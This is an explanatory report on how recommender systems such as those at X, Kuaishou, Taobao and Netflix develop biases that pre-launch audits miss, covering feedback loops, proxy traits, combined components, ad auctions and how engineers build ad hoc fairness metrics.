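# Detecting Unexpected Bias in Live Recommender Systems

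## Recommender systems, bias, and checks before launch

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a larger stock. These systems fill video feeds, shop front pages, social media timelines and lists of job vacancies. Providers are the people and firms behind the items, such as creators, sellers and employers. An impression is one showing of one item to one user. A screen has room for only a handful of items from a stock that may run to billions, so the system determines which providers get seen as well as which items users see.

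Recommender systems do not treat everyone alike. Companies check for systematic differences between groups before launch and catch some of them. Others surface only once the public is using the system, in forms that nobody had thought to check for. The methods for finding these remaining differences depend on how the system works, what it records, and what the ordinary checks cover.

### How a recommender system picks items

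Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, a teaching page for developers, describes a common design with three stages. First, fast, rough models narrow the catalogue to a smaller set of candidates. On YouTube, this reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. A slower, more precise model then scores and ranks the candidates. The last stage, re-ranking, adjusts the list for factors the score leaves out. It removes items the user has explicitly disliked, moves fresher ones up, and can also make the list more varied or fair.

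The social network X has published much of its code, which makes the ranking easier to follow than usual. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced a post through the 2025 release. The system gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts that the viewer follows and some from strangers. For each post a model predicts 15 probabilities: that the viewer will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. If p₁ to p₁₅ are those probabilities and w₁ to w₁₅ are the weights that X gives to each kind of engagement, then

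score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Multipliers then change the score. By default, the code multiplies a reply's score by 0.75, and by 0.75 again if the viewer does not follow its author, which leaves 0.5625 of the original. X can override these defaults in production, and the release does not contain the weights that X used. Filters remove duplicates, posts older than 48 hours and posts that X's classifiers flag as unsafe, and a final step mixes what remains with advertisements and other modules. These details are already out of date. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that X released a newer version in January 2026 and in August published weights that cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0.

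What a team can later learn about a bias depends on what the system wrote down along the way. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RecFlow*, published request logs from the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, covering some 42,000 users over 37 days. Kuaishou divides the three stages into six steps. In the last two weeks, when the logging was fullest, the published data held the following for each request:

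| Stage | Kuaishou's step | Videos left | What the published logs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | Retrieval | 8,000 | No full list |
| Ranking | Pre-ranking | 3,000 | A sample of 40 rejected videos |
| Ranking | Coarse ranking | 500 | A sample of 40 rejected videos |
| Ranking | Ranking | 120 | Every video, with its position |
| Adjusting the list | Re-ranking | 10 | Every video, with its position |
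| Adjusting the list | Edge ranking | 6 | Every video, whether the user really saw it, and what the user did |

The field for whether the user saw a video matters because users don't see every video the system recommends. Kuaishou's feed shows one video at a time, and people close the app before they reach the sixth.

Li and colleagues sampled the early rejections because storing all of them would have taken too much space. Their logs still cover more than earlier public datasets, which held only items that users had seen. About 89% of the 82 million videos in the Kuaishou data were never shown to users. But such logs have no record of videos that the retrieval step never picked, so anyone who suspects a bias at that step needs a separate list of everything the system could have chosen.

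Other platforms make similar compromises. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes an addition to the video feed of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, that saves the 200 highest-scoring unshown candidates from each session and logs impressions in parallel. Companies usually discard such candidates, but they train the system on records of what users saw and did. Training on these records creates a feedback loop in which past recommendations shape the data that the system learns from next.

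Some recommender systems don't have three separate stages. *OneTrans-V2* (2026) still treats the cascade as the industrial norm, but the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a single generative model that matched the whole multi-stage system in a one-week test on 5% of traffic in Kuaishou's main apps. *TGR* (2026) describes another deployed system with the same aim. A team that replaces its cascade with a single model presumably loses the intermediate lists, and with them the easiest way to see where an item dropped out.

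### Users and providers

A recommender system can treat people differently on two sides. *RecSys Fairness Metrics* (Smith and Beattie, 2022) distinguishes providers, who create or supply what the system recommends, from consumers, whom most of the literature calls users. The two groups want different things from the system. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025), a doctoral thesis, explains that researchers usually judge the treatment of users by how well the recommendations suit them. For providers, the usual measure is exposure, meaning the impressions that an item or group receives, sometimes weighted by position on the screen because people look at the top first. Exposure can lead to income, since a musician may earn a royalty when a listener plays a recommended song.

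*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports a bias between groups of users on X. Researchers ran 1,120 synthetic accounts in 2024 and compared the algorithmic For You feed with the chronological feed of followed accounts. The For You feed amplified toxic content by 80.3% for left-leaning accounts, but the researchers found no significant effect for right-leaning accounts. Synthetic accounts only imitate people, so the exact figure may not apply to real users, but the gap between the two groups is too wide to be explained by noise.

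Amazon's shop has favoured Amazon's own products even where competing products had better reviews. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of how a recommender system can harm sellers.

The interests of users and creators can conflict. A service that promotes little-known creators may show some users videos that suit them less well, and a check that covers only one group would miss harm to the other.

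### Bias and unfairness

A bias is a systematic difference in what a system does for different groups, whether or not the difference is wrong. Unfairness is a bias that people judge ethically or legally unacceptable. Yan and colleagues make much the same distinction. *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (2026) relays a more formal version, in which bias is a mismatch with the real-world distribution and unfairness is a mismatch with the distribution that human values call for. Oddly, under that version a system that faithfully copied an unjust world would be unfair but not biased. The broader definition avoids this because it counts any systematic difference between groups as a bias, including one copied from the world.

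Many biases look defensible. The multiplier that X applies to posts from strangers in effect disadvantages authors with few followers, who depend on strangers for their reach. Many people would still think it sensible to favour accounts that the viewer chose to follow. Some platforms may want to give paying users better recommendations, and Rampisela cites researchers who argue that this is fair. Whether a difference in treatment is lawful can also depend on the service. Yan and colleagues point out that US law forbids racial discrimination in recommendations for jobs but not for dates.

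A measurement can establish a bias, but calling that bias unfair requires a further argument, and people who agree on the numbers may disagree about that argument. Much of the confusion in practice comes from treating bias and unfairness as the same thing. Engineers often say "debiasing" when they mean making a system fairer, as did those Yan and colleagues interviewed.

### What a pre-launch audit usually does

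In a pre-launch audit, a team checks a system for bias, using stored data or tests, before it serves the public. The team chooses a metric and the groups to compare, computes the metric for each group, and compares the result with a limit.

Law and company policy often suggest grouping by gender, ethnicity or religion, but the available data limit the choice. The survey *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that such attributes are rarely available for providers. The Kuaishou logs, for example, list the viewer's age, gender and province but identify a video's author only by a number.

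Teams usually compute the metric through offline evaluation. They take stored records of what users clicked, watched or bought, train the system on one part, often the earlier part, and test how well its recommendations match the rest. A standard measure is precision at k, the share of the top k recommendations that the user liked, according to the records. Offline evaluation is inexpensive, and a team can test many models quickly. Its best-known defect is that it counts an item the user never rated or clicked as a bad recommendation, though the user may never have come across it.

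Rampisela explains that an audit comparing two groups typically takes the difference or the ratio between their scores. If precision at 10 averages 0.3 for women and 0.4 for men, the difference is 0.1 and the ratio is 0.75. This system would pass if the team allows differences of up to 0.15, but fail if the team requires a ratio of at least 0.8. With more than two groups, the audit may average the differences between pairs or measure the spread of scores across all the groups.

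The limit is often the least reliable part of a pre-launch check. Rampisela describes two fairness measures, each running from 0 (fairest) to 1 (least fair), that researchers applied to the same set of systems. One measure gave scores between 0 and 0.04, the other between 0.6 and 1. With a limit of 0.1, every system would pass on the first measure and fail on the second. An unfairness score of 0.03 therefore means little unless the reader knows what scores that measure tends to give.

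Smith and Beattie add that a team should measure each component separately, from retrieval to re-ranking, and must set the parameters and thresholds before it measures anything. They warn that a team may feel rushed to "just choose one" metric.

That fits what Yan and colleagues heard in 2022, when they interviewed 11 engineers and researchers at seven large technology companies. Early in a project, the legal team told the engineers which personal attributes the system must not use. The engineers then guessed where unfairness might lie, mostly from experience, and reused metrics from earlier projects. One of them called these first metrics "intuition-based". Before release, they searched the results by hand for anything odd, in several rounds. The company's fairness specialists typically joined only after testing on live users had begun, and every interviewee spent 10% or less of their working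 time on fairness. Eleven people are too few to represent the industry, and habits may have changed since 2022. But each of those companies serves more than a billion customers, so the account describes how some very large systems were released.

Formal frameworks require more than the arithmetic described above. Bekavac and Mayer summarise one called SMACTR, which Raji and colleagues designed for companies auditing their own systems. Its five documented stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection, and the arithmetic belongs only to testing. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users there to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including harm to fundamental rights, and it lists the design of recommender systems as a factor in those risks.

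Once a model has done well offline, teams commonly try it in an A/B test, an experiment that gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. Because the groups are random, if they behave more differently than chance would explain, the version is the likely reason. For more than a week at Taobao, Fan and colleagues kept 10% of traffic on the existing feed and gave another 5–10% a feed with an extra source of candidates. The new feed raised the number of newly encountered video categories by 3.47%, a statistically significant change. Total video views rose by 0.36%, which could have been due to chance.

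This test was not meant to compare groups, and none of the measures that Fan and colleagues report for it compare different groups of creators or different groups of users. A successful A/B test therefore does not rule out bias. The averages can rise while one group loses, and nobody will notice unless someone breaks the results down by group.

### When the bias was not on the list

An unexpected bias is one whose group, harm or cause was missing from the audit's list. The engineers Yan and colleagues interviewed spoke of "hidden" biases, but "unexpected" is more useful because someone can check the list to see whether a bias qualifies. The term is also relative, since a bias that one company checks for every month may be unexpected at another.

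An audit that compares men with women will not reveal a gap between urban and rural users. An audit can also compare the right groups but measure the wrong harm. If X had checked only how well its recommendations suited left-leaning and right-leaning users, it could have missed the difference in toxic content. Causes are even easier to overlook. A team may test the ranking model for the right groups and find nothing, while a filter two steps later removes one group's items.

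Imagine a video service with 10,000 creators and 1,000,000 impressions a day. Before launch, its team compared creators by gender and by region, and the system passed. After launch, creators with older phones complain that the service rarely shows their videos. These 2,000 creators upload 15% of the eligible videos (those the service could have shown) and get 12% of the impressions.

The team can use the last two figures to calculate an exposure ratio, which is a group's share of impressions divided by its share of the items that could have been shown. The audit pass does not help the team decide whether the complaint is justified, because nobody had compared creators by the phone they use.

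## Why checks before launch miss some biases

The audit in the video example could have covered creators with older phones if its list of groups had been longer. Audits miss other biases even when the right group is on the list. The team may lack the data that would reveal these biases, or the biases may arise only after launch or when several parts of the system work together.

### Stored data covers only what an older system showed

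Stored records contain users' reactions only to the items that an earlier system chose for them. Suppose the video service's old ranking model rarely showed videos from older phones, so those videos collected few clicks. When the team tests new models on these records, a model that ranks the same videos low scores well, and a model that ranks them high appears to make mistakes. The team launches the first model, and next year's records have the same gap.

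Collecting more usage data of the same kind doesn't close the gap, as *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026) points out about academic e-books that nobody opens.

The gap is widest for obscure items. In MovieLens, a film ratings dataset that researchers often use, about 20% of the films receive around 65% of the ratings. *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* found that, in four such datasets, high ratings also cluster on popular items. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) warns that tests on records like these may favour models that recommend popular items more heavily, and underrate models that find relevant but little-seen items. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) had already noted, in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, that such tests favour systems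 similar to the one that produced the data.

Netflix reports the same distortion in its own logs. It has a system that chooses which images and other media assets each member sees. According to *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026), production logs systematically underrate a new model whenever it disagrees with the old one. Netflix therefore sets aside a small fraction of traffic, lets a random rule choose the asset, and logs the probability of each choice. It then weights each result by the inverse of that probability. In the simplest case the estimate is

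estimated reward = (1/n) × Σ (m × r ÷ p)

Here n is the number of random impressions. For each impression, r is 1 if the member pressed play and 0 otherwise, p is the rule's probability of choosing that asset, and m is 1 if the new model would have made the same choice and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the rule shows image A on 800 of 1,000 impressions and image B on the other 200. A gets 80 plays and B gets 30, so A looks far better by raw count. Dividing each count by the probability of showing that image gives 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 plays per 1,000 impressions for a model that always shows A, and 30 ÷ 0.2 = 150 for one that always shows B.

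The method has limits when used to look for bias. If the rule never shows an item, p is zero and no weighting can recover the missing reactions. If it shows an item once in 1,000 times, each play counts as 1,000, so the estimate for a small group may rest on a handful of plays. Randomising among a few images has little downside, but randomising across a catalogue of billions would fill feeds with videos users don't want. The method also needs random traffic from a live service, which a company launching its first system doesn't have.

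### Feedback loops

A bias small enough to pass an audit can grow afterwards. Take two equally good videos, A and B. Whoever sees either one clicks on it 10% of the time. On the first day the system gives out 1,000 impressions, and by chance A gets 600 of them. A therefore collects 60 clicks and B collects 40. Suppose each day's exposure follows the square of the previous day's clicks. On day two A's share is

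60² ÷ (60² + 40²) = 3,600 ÷ 5,200 ≈ 69%

The same rule then applies to the new clicks. If A and B stand for two groups with equal numbers of videos, B's exposure ratio is its share of impressions divided by 0.5:

| Day | A's share of impressions | B's share | B's exposure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 69% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 3 | 84% | 16% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 96% | 4% | 0.08 |

A team that required a ratio of at least 0.8 would pass this system on the first day and fail it on the second. Users' tastes never changed, and the click rate stayed at 10% for both videos, but anyone who looked only at total clicks on day three would conclude that people preferred A by about five to one.

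The result depends heavily on the square. If exposure were proportional to clicks, A would stay at 60%. Real systems often respond more steeply, because a slightly higher score can move an item to the top of the list, where far more people see it. But nobody can determine the true exponent from the stored data, and it may differ from one part of a service to another.

Researchers have studied such loops mainly through simulation, since companies rarely open their systems to outsiders. In an early example, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated 100 users whose tastes stayed fixed, and compared models trained once with models retrained at every step on the clicks that earlier recommendations had produced. Retraining made users behave more alike without making them better off. *T-RECS* (2021), which describes a later simulation tool, explains that the benchmark was a world where everyone got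 the recommendations that best matched their tastes. The users who got the least value from the system also had their behaviour pulled furthest towards everyone else's, a disparity that an average over all users would have hidden.

Two simulations from 2026 are more detailed, and perhaps more realistic. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated two years of choices, starting from the real histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 Last.fm listeners. It tested eight recommendation methods, retrained the models every month, and varied how often users followed a recommendation, from never to always. Within each run, the mix of items users consumed became narrower month after month, under every method. But by the end, users who followed recommendations more often had generally consumed a more varied mix than those who followed them less, clearly so on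 Last.fm and only slightly on Amazon. An auditor who saw only that comparison would miss the narrowing and conclude that the recommendations had broadened people's tastes.

Barlacchi and colleagues found this narrowing at every rate at which simulated users followed recommendations, including zero. Recommendations can't be the only cause, because the simulated users lean towards popular and familiar items even when left alone. The evidence on sales is stronger. Under one method, the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (every item sells equally) towards 1 (one item gets all the sales), was 0.71 when Amazon users ignored recommendations and 0.95 when they always followed them. Other methods concentrated sales much less, so a feedback loop's effect depends on the method as well as the data.

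In the other study, *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026), 1,000 artificial users reacted to posts at random, so no post was better than any other. The network ran for 60 days, and posts left the feed after 72 hours. When the feed ranked posts by total reactions, about half of the creators were never shown, and only 1.8% of the available posts appeared in anyone's feed, compared with 38.4% when it showed the newest first. A post's reactions in its first ten hours predicted its later exposure almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.98. As with videos A and B, small chance differences decided which creators became visible.

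Another of their tests shows why the choice of metric matters. They filled 60% of the feed with posts from followed accounts and again ranked by popularity. Every creator appeared in somebody's feed, so the system would have passed a check of whether each creator was ever shown. But the Gini coefficient for creators was still 0.72, nearly the same as the 0.73 under popularity ranking without the follower rule, and the extra exposure went to creators who already had many connections. Methods that matched users with similar tastes spread exposure widely, but Morini and colleagues caution that this depended on the random reactions. Other studies, using real data with established hits, have found that such methods amplify popularity.

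Feedback loops can hurt users as well as providers. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how a group that gets poor recommendations supplies less data. The next model then fits the group even worse. This can happen even if the first model treated the group only slightly worse than others.

There is less evidence from live systems. One study used a browser extension to collect the feeds of 715 active American users of X in September and October 2024. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that posts from followed accounts reflected users' stated values, while posts the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with them. Replies made up 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have a disproportionate effect. People replied to posts that angered them, and the algorithm treated the replies as interest and showed them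 more such posts. The pattern was stronger for Democrats. The study was observational, and its co-author Ziv Epstein said the reason for the party difference was unclear. It could reflect how much right-wing content was on X, or how Democrats tend to respond to it.

Companies could look for such effects when they test retrained models, but published studies often do not. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) reviewed studies of ways to correct bias from feedback loops and found that 54% measured only performance, such as click rate, and used no fairness metric to check whether the correction had worked. Studies that used A/B tests were among the most likely to measure performance.

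### Traits that act through content

Teams often rely on removing gender, age and ethnicity from a model's data to prevent discrimination, but other recorded traits can act as proxies for them. Where a person lives and the words they write can both indicate ethnicity. This problem is more prominent in recommenders built on language models because they process the text of posts directly.

The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment, *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, November 2026). It used 10,000 posts from X by 1,000 people who had answered a YouGov survey, which recorded nine traits, including age, gender, race, income and political ideology. The survey data are the experiment's main strength, because earlier auditors usually guessed such traits from the same text that the model was ranking.

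The researchers divided the posts into 100 pools of 100 and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick the best ten from each. They tried six instructions, such as choosing the most informative posts or the most controversial ones. They also varied what the model could see, from the text alone to the text plus follower counts, likes and the author's survey answers. Every combination used the same 100 pools, so differences between the results could not come from different posts.

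The models favoured some groups even when given only text. The main measure was a group's share of the chosen posts minus its share of the posts passed over. Averaged across models and instructions, this difference was +3.5 percentage points for authors aged 65 or older and −2.7 for those aged 25–34. It was +3.8 points for authors on the political left, +2.6 for those on the right and −4.9 for centrists. For Black authors, it ranged from −1.6 to −2.7 points, depending on the model.

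Much of the age gap arises because all three models strongly preferred posts about news and social issues, which made up 48.7% of what the oldest authors wrote but only 15.3% of what authors aged 18–24 wrote. A model can therefore favour older people without any data on age. However, when Pagan and colleagues controlled for topic, length, tone and similar features, 53 of the 78 significant links between demographic groups and selection remained significant, though the links typically shrank by about a third. Some of the remaining effect may come from unmeasured features of language.

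Adding likes and follower counts generally widened the gaps, though older authors lost part of their advantage. Adding the authors' survey answers as well changed comparatively little. Teams that rely on hiding protected traits prevent one kind of discrimination, but most of the skew in this experiment was present even without those traits.

The average gap in favour of men also depended on the prompt. It reached 11.5 points when the researchers asked for posts that would start a debate, but was close to zero when they asked for popular posts. Rewording a prompt, which might take a product team an afternoon, can therefore invalidate an earlier audit.

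The exact figures may differ in a real feed. The models ranked fixed pools without personal history or a feedback loop, and the panel was older and more centrist than X's users as a whole. The panel included only 17 Asian authors, and all three models now have successors. Still, the experiment establishes that a text-only ranking can favour some demographic groups, so it is a poor answer to a complaint to say that the model isn't given gender.

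### Parts that pass alone and fail together

Different teams often build the retrieval, ranking and re-ranking models, and each team may test its own part. Suppose each of the three stages lets one group's videos through at 85% of the rate for another group. Each stage passes a rule that requires a ratio of at least 0.8, but the combined ratio is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61, which fails.

Components that each treat two groups equally can also produce unequal results when combined. Suppose two filters, each tested on the full set of videos, accept 50 of 100 videos from group A and 50 of 100 from group B. In group A, both filters accept the same 50 videos, so 50 pass both. In group B, the second filter accepts only the 50 that the first rejects, so none pass both. Testing each filter separately would show no difference between the groups.

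*Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2021) is the standard treatment of this problem for recommender systems. It shows that fair parts do not guarantee a fair whole, and works out conditions under which they do. On several datasets, including one from a large live recommender system, improving the individual parts achieved most of the fairness the researchers wanted from the complete system. Testing the parts is therefore worthwhile, but someone also has to test the final list.

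In advertising, who sees an advert also depends on other advertisers' bids, which no single team controls. Say an employer bids 10 cents to show a job advert to anyone, man or woman, while other advertisers bid 8 cents for a man's attention and 12 cents for a woman's. The employer wins the auctions for men and loses those for women, so only men see the job. This happens even though the employer asked for a neutral audience and the auction applied the same rule to all bids.

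Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) documented a milder version in *Algorithmic Bias?*. They ran an advert for careers in science and technology in 191 countries and set it to be shown to both men and women. Over 20% more men than women saw it. Women who saw the advert were no less likely to click, so lack of interest did not explain the gap. Price was the more likely reason, since advertisers pay more to reach young women.

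In the same year, *Discrimination through Optimization*, by Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, identified a further cause: Facebook's predictions of who would find each advert relevant. The researchers bought Facebook adverts for different jobs and specified the same audience for all of them. In the most extreme cases, 90% of the people reached by adverts for lumber jobs were men, and 85% of those reached by adverts for supermarket cashiers were women. The skew persisted when the researchers made the pictures almost transparent, so that software could still read them but people saw a blank image. Users' reactions to the pictures could not have caused the remaining skew.

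A possible objection was that the jobs required different qualifications. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) addressed this in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* by pairing adverts for jobs with similar requirements but different shares of men and women among existing staff. They still found delivery skewed by gender on Facebook, but not on LinkedIn. In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Justice Department and agreed to build a system that compares the people eligible to see a housing advert with those who see it, and reduces the difference. The delivery systems in these experiments have since changed, but the mechanism remains wherever items compete for space. Outside advertising, for example, a creator's exposure depends partly on what everyone else uploads that day.

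### Faults and changes after the audit

An audit describes one version of a system at one time. Engineers then change the code, data sources fail, and different people join.

On July 13, 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a change that would make posts more visible to mutuals (people who follow each other). He said, "We noticed this data was missing from the algo" (full statement in Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*). As a result, friends had appeared less often in people's replies, and the reply section had felt like a battle with strangers. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) gives the same account. Presumably the fault most harmed people whose audience consists mainly of friends.

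Bier did not explain how X found the fault. "We noticed" could mean that a metric moved, a user complained or an engineer spotted the fault while reading the code. The announcement also left out when the data went missing, so nobody outside X can tell how long the fault lasted.

In August, after leaving the job, Bier said publicly that X had known that angry replies were causing people to see more posts that angered them. 404 Media quotes Bier as saying that in July X gave its reply predictor a 15-fold boost for posts by friends, which cut those angering posts by an order of magnitude. This is probably the same change that the July statement describes. The July statement describes an omission that somebody discovered, whereas the August one describes a known side effect that X decided to correct. Both may be true. X published no data behind the claimed reduction, and the case is weak evidence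 for any particular detection method, but it does show that a large platform can run without a basic signal until someone notices in production.

A code audit might not have helped. The 2025 code marked down replies from strangers, so anyone reading it would have expected friends to have an advantage. X has since replaced that release, and published code does not show whether the live system receives the data the code expects.

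Bias can also grow when the user base changes, even if the system develops no new fault. Suppose a video service has a safety filter that wrongly removes 2% of English videos and 10% of Portuguese ones. At launch, Portuguese videos are 0.1% of uploads, too few for the audit to report separately. The service then becomes popular in Brazil, and a year later they are 20% of uploads. The filter's error rates have not changed, but it now wrongly removes far more Portuguese videos, and the audit report still records a pass. New users may also behave differently from earlier users of the same age or gender, so the audit's results may no longer hold even for the groups it covered.

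### What a better audit could catch

Bias through content is the easiest of these to find before launch. The YouGov experiment was an offline test, and a company could repeat it on its own candidates if some creators volunteered their traits. The main difficulty would be recruiting enough people from small groups. The team should also rerun the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

Checks before launch can also catch biases that arise when the system's parts work together, provided that the team runs the same items through the complete system and counts how many remain for each group. Stored logs are enough for this if they include the full set of items before any filtering. Biases caused by competition are harder to catch, because rival adverts and uploads change by the hour. A test can replay yesterday's auction, but the other bidders may respond differently once the new system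 is live.

An audit can only reduce the uncertainty caused by missing reactions. Random traffic helps, though it is live data on a small scale. Repeating the audit with a different split between training and test data is an easy precaution. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that this choice alone can substantially change which system looks best, so a pass that disappears under another reasonable split is weak evidence. It also warns that even perfect stored data may miss feedback loops, interface effects and users' long-term satisfaction.

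A team can use simulation to learn whether a feedback loop is likely and which groups it might disadvantage. But the team can't predict from a simulation how fast a gap will grow, because that depends on how real people respond. It therefore has to measure the same groups repeatedly after launch, using methods suited to detecting gradual change rather than making a single comparison.

Ordinary software tests can catch some faults, such as by refusing to run a model when one of its inputs is empty. They do not protect against a data source that fails in March, after a January audit, or against a new population of users. To catch these problems, someone has to keep monitoring the live system and decide in advance what would justify an investigation.

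## How teams build their own bias metrics

When a team suspects a bias that its audit did not cover, it often has no ready-made measure for it, so it writes an ad hoc metric for that one system and suspected problem. Companies rarely publish these metrics. One of the few public accounts of how engineers develop them comes from Yan and colleagues' interviews with 11 practitioners at seven large technology companies. The study is small, four years old and based on self-reports. The researchers did not examine the metrics themselves, so the interviews can show how teams build them but not how many biases the teams find or miss.

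### The interviews

Yan and colleagues held the interviews by video over three weeks in 2022, each lasting 45 minutes to an hour. They found participants through social media, direct emails and referrals. The 11 participants all built recommender systems and averaged just over five years' experience. Some feared giving away company secrets, so the researchers offered to take notes instead of recording. The researchers asked about a recent project first and fairness later, to see how large a part fairness played before anyone raised the subject.

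Yan and colleagues acknowledge that people who agree to discuss fairness probably care about it more than their coworkers do, and they don't estimate how common the problems are. They interviewed nobody from a legal, data or fairness team, so the complaints about fairness teams below come only from people outside those teams.

### From a first guess to a revised metric

Yan and colleagues divide the work on bias into three phases, which follow the ordinary stages of a project:

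| Phase | Stage of the project | Where the metrics come from | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototyping | Collecting and preparing data | Earlier projects, to test guesses about the data | Legal and data teams |
| Internal | Testing the model on stored data | The same metrics, plus a search by hand for odd results | Nobody new |
| Collaborative | Testing and running the model with real users | New metrics, in response to users' feedback and data | Fairness team |

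One participant preferred to check the first guesses with hand-written code, because "experience is key to debiasing". Another said that searching for odd results "is not fun". The search also misses whatever the stored data leaves out.

Engineers can discover biases they missed once real users start using the system, and one said this was "not rare". The team then revises its metrics and may also change the training data or the model. By the end of a typical project, it has written more than five new metrics (about five, according to another passage in the same paper).

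In the video service example, the team's first metrics might compare creators by gender and region because an earlier project did. The complaint about older phones would prompt the team to add a new metric. They would have written it before launch only if someone on the team had already seen phones cause problems.

### Why engineers pass over published metrics

Researchers have published dozens of fairness metrics for recommender systems, but the engineers generally did not start from them, partly because they lacked time. One participant who had found little useful literature admitted they had not had time to search seriously. Another said that even when a relevant paper exists, the team still has to work out a formula and implement it, because the details depend so much on the product.

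Some published metrics also depend on conditions that a live service doesn't meet. In the doctoral dissertation *Measuring the Immeasurable*, Smith (2025) describes collecting 42 papers for a guide to fairness metrics and keeping 24. Some of the rest offered no new metric. Others relied on assumptions that fail on a large platform, for example that engineers know the correct ranking and can compare the system's output with it.

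The number of groups is another problem. Many metrics suit a comparison of two or three, but the engineers spoke of thousands. "I cannot look through thousands of groups", one participant said. Two genders, six age bands, 50 regions and five languages already make 3,000 combinations, and many of these contain hardly any data.

A team may also have several goals. One participant had to ensure equal treatment of job seekers in one region while checking that advertisers in several regions followed different rules. Work on one goal left less time for the other, although the two did not conflict.

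Published work did help indirectly. One engineer used checklists even when they did not directly address the problem, because they helped the engineer think it through and feel more confident in the decision.

The engineers were more wary of published fixes than of published metrics, because a badly chosen fix changes what millions of people see, while a bad metric wastes time and may mislead the team. "If the model performance drops a lot, it is a disaster", one said. The fear is reasonable, given Smith and Beattie's complaint that academic papers tend to demonstrate fairness metrics on toy examples, which give an engineer little idea of what will happen in production.

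A/B tests reduce this risk, since a team can try a fix on a small share of traffic and withdraw it. Some of the fairness experts Smith interviewed described a further safeguard, which is to improve fairness as far as possible without letting a business metric fall by more than an agreed amount. If closing a gap would reduce viewing time by 0.5% and the agreed maximum is 0.2%, the team launches a weaker fix and part of the gap remains. This protects the product well, but the amount of unfairness the team accepts then depends on the business metric.

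### What happened when engineers had a guide

Lack of reading time is only part of the problem, so a good summary of the literature would not fully solve it. Smith tried something close to such a summary at Spotify, as an intern working with Lex Beattie and Henriette Cramer. They arranged the metrics from the 24 papers in a decision tree. Fifteen practitioners each picked a recommender system they knew and a harm it might cause, then used the tree to find a suitable metric.

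The tree's first question was whether the harm fell on users or providers, and its second was whether to compare individuals or groups. For groups of providers, another question was whether they appeared too rarely across all recommendations or too low on particular lists. Each path ended in a category of metrics.

Many of the practitioners still struggled. One suspected that recommendations reinforced stereotypes about countries, but could not tell whether to measure the harm to listeners or to artists. Another wanted to know whether lesser-known artists got too little exposure, but saw no reason to choose between comparing their exposure with a target and comparing it with that of another group of artists.

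Four participants said that choosing between individuals and groups was one of their easiest decisions, but all four chose the option that seemed to fit the research definitions less well. One was the participant concerned about countries, who chose a metric for individuals although the question was about groups. Another participant chose the path that used the word "utility" because managers already used it and would approve the work more readily.

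Smith acknowledges that the tree's either/or questions may have caused some of this difficulty. The study also covers a single company and relies on Smith's own judgement that four people chose badly. But it has an advantage over the study by Yan and colleagues, because Smith watched people try to choose a metric instead of asking them to remember how they had chosen one.

Neither of the two studies found a standard procedure for choosing a metric. In both, practitioners struggled to decide whose interests came first and wanted clearer guidance from others. However, both studies found some participants through referrals, so they may have reached similar people. The practitioners at Spotify wanted fairness experts, product managers and user researchers to share the decision about which metric to use. One had a previous employer that left it to whichever engineers wrote the code. *Challenges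 in Translating Research to Practice for Evaluating Fairness and Bias* (2022), an industry talk, warned that practitioners, who are often not experts, may use metrics that suit their product badly.

### Time and late advice

Everyone Yan and colleagues interviewed spent more than half of their working time on models and 10% or less on fairness. In a 40-hour week, that leaves at most four hours to invent metrics, search results by hand, answer the fairness team and write things down. The engineers did not see a bias as an emergency, unlike an outage, which gets immediate attention.

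Most were neutral about having more time. One said the harm done by a former employer's platform was "not so 'bad'", so there was no incentive to spend half the week on it. Another wished for more time but understood why management preferred work on "important" metrics. Smith heard similar things from 21 fairness experts in industry and academia. One said product teams sometimes had no capacity in a given quarter and asked the evaluators to come back in three to six months. Another pointed out that people prioritize the work that gets them promoted.

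All seven companies had a fairness team, but it typically joined a project during live testing, when the project already had its own abbreviations and a long history of decisions. Engineers told Yan and colleagues that the team's advice sometimes concerned an outdated design or used terms from psychology and communication that they did not know. One said the collaboration would have been closer if the fairness team had joined earlier.

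Most engineers could decide for themselves whether to follow the advice. If it meant removing one feature from the model, they normally did so, but they held a wider discussion first if it meant a lot of work. This is a sensible way to run a busy team, but it favours easy fixes over important ones.

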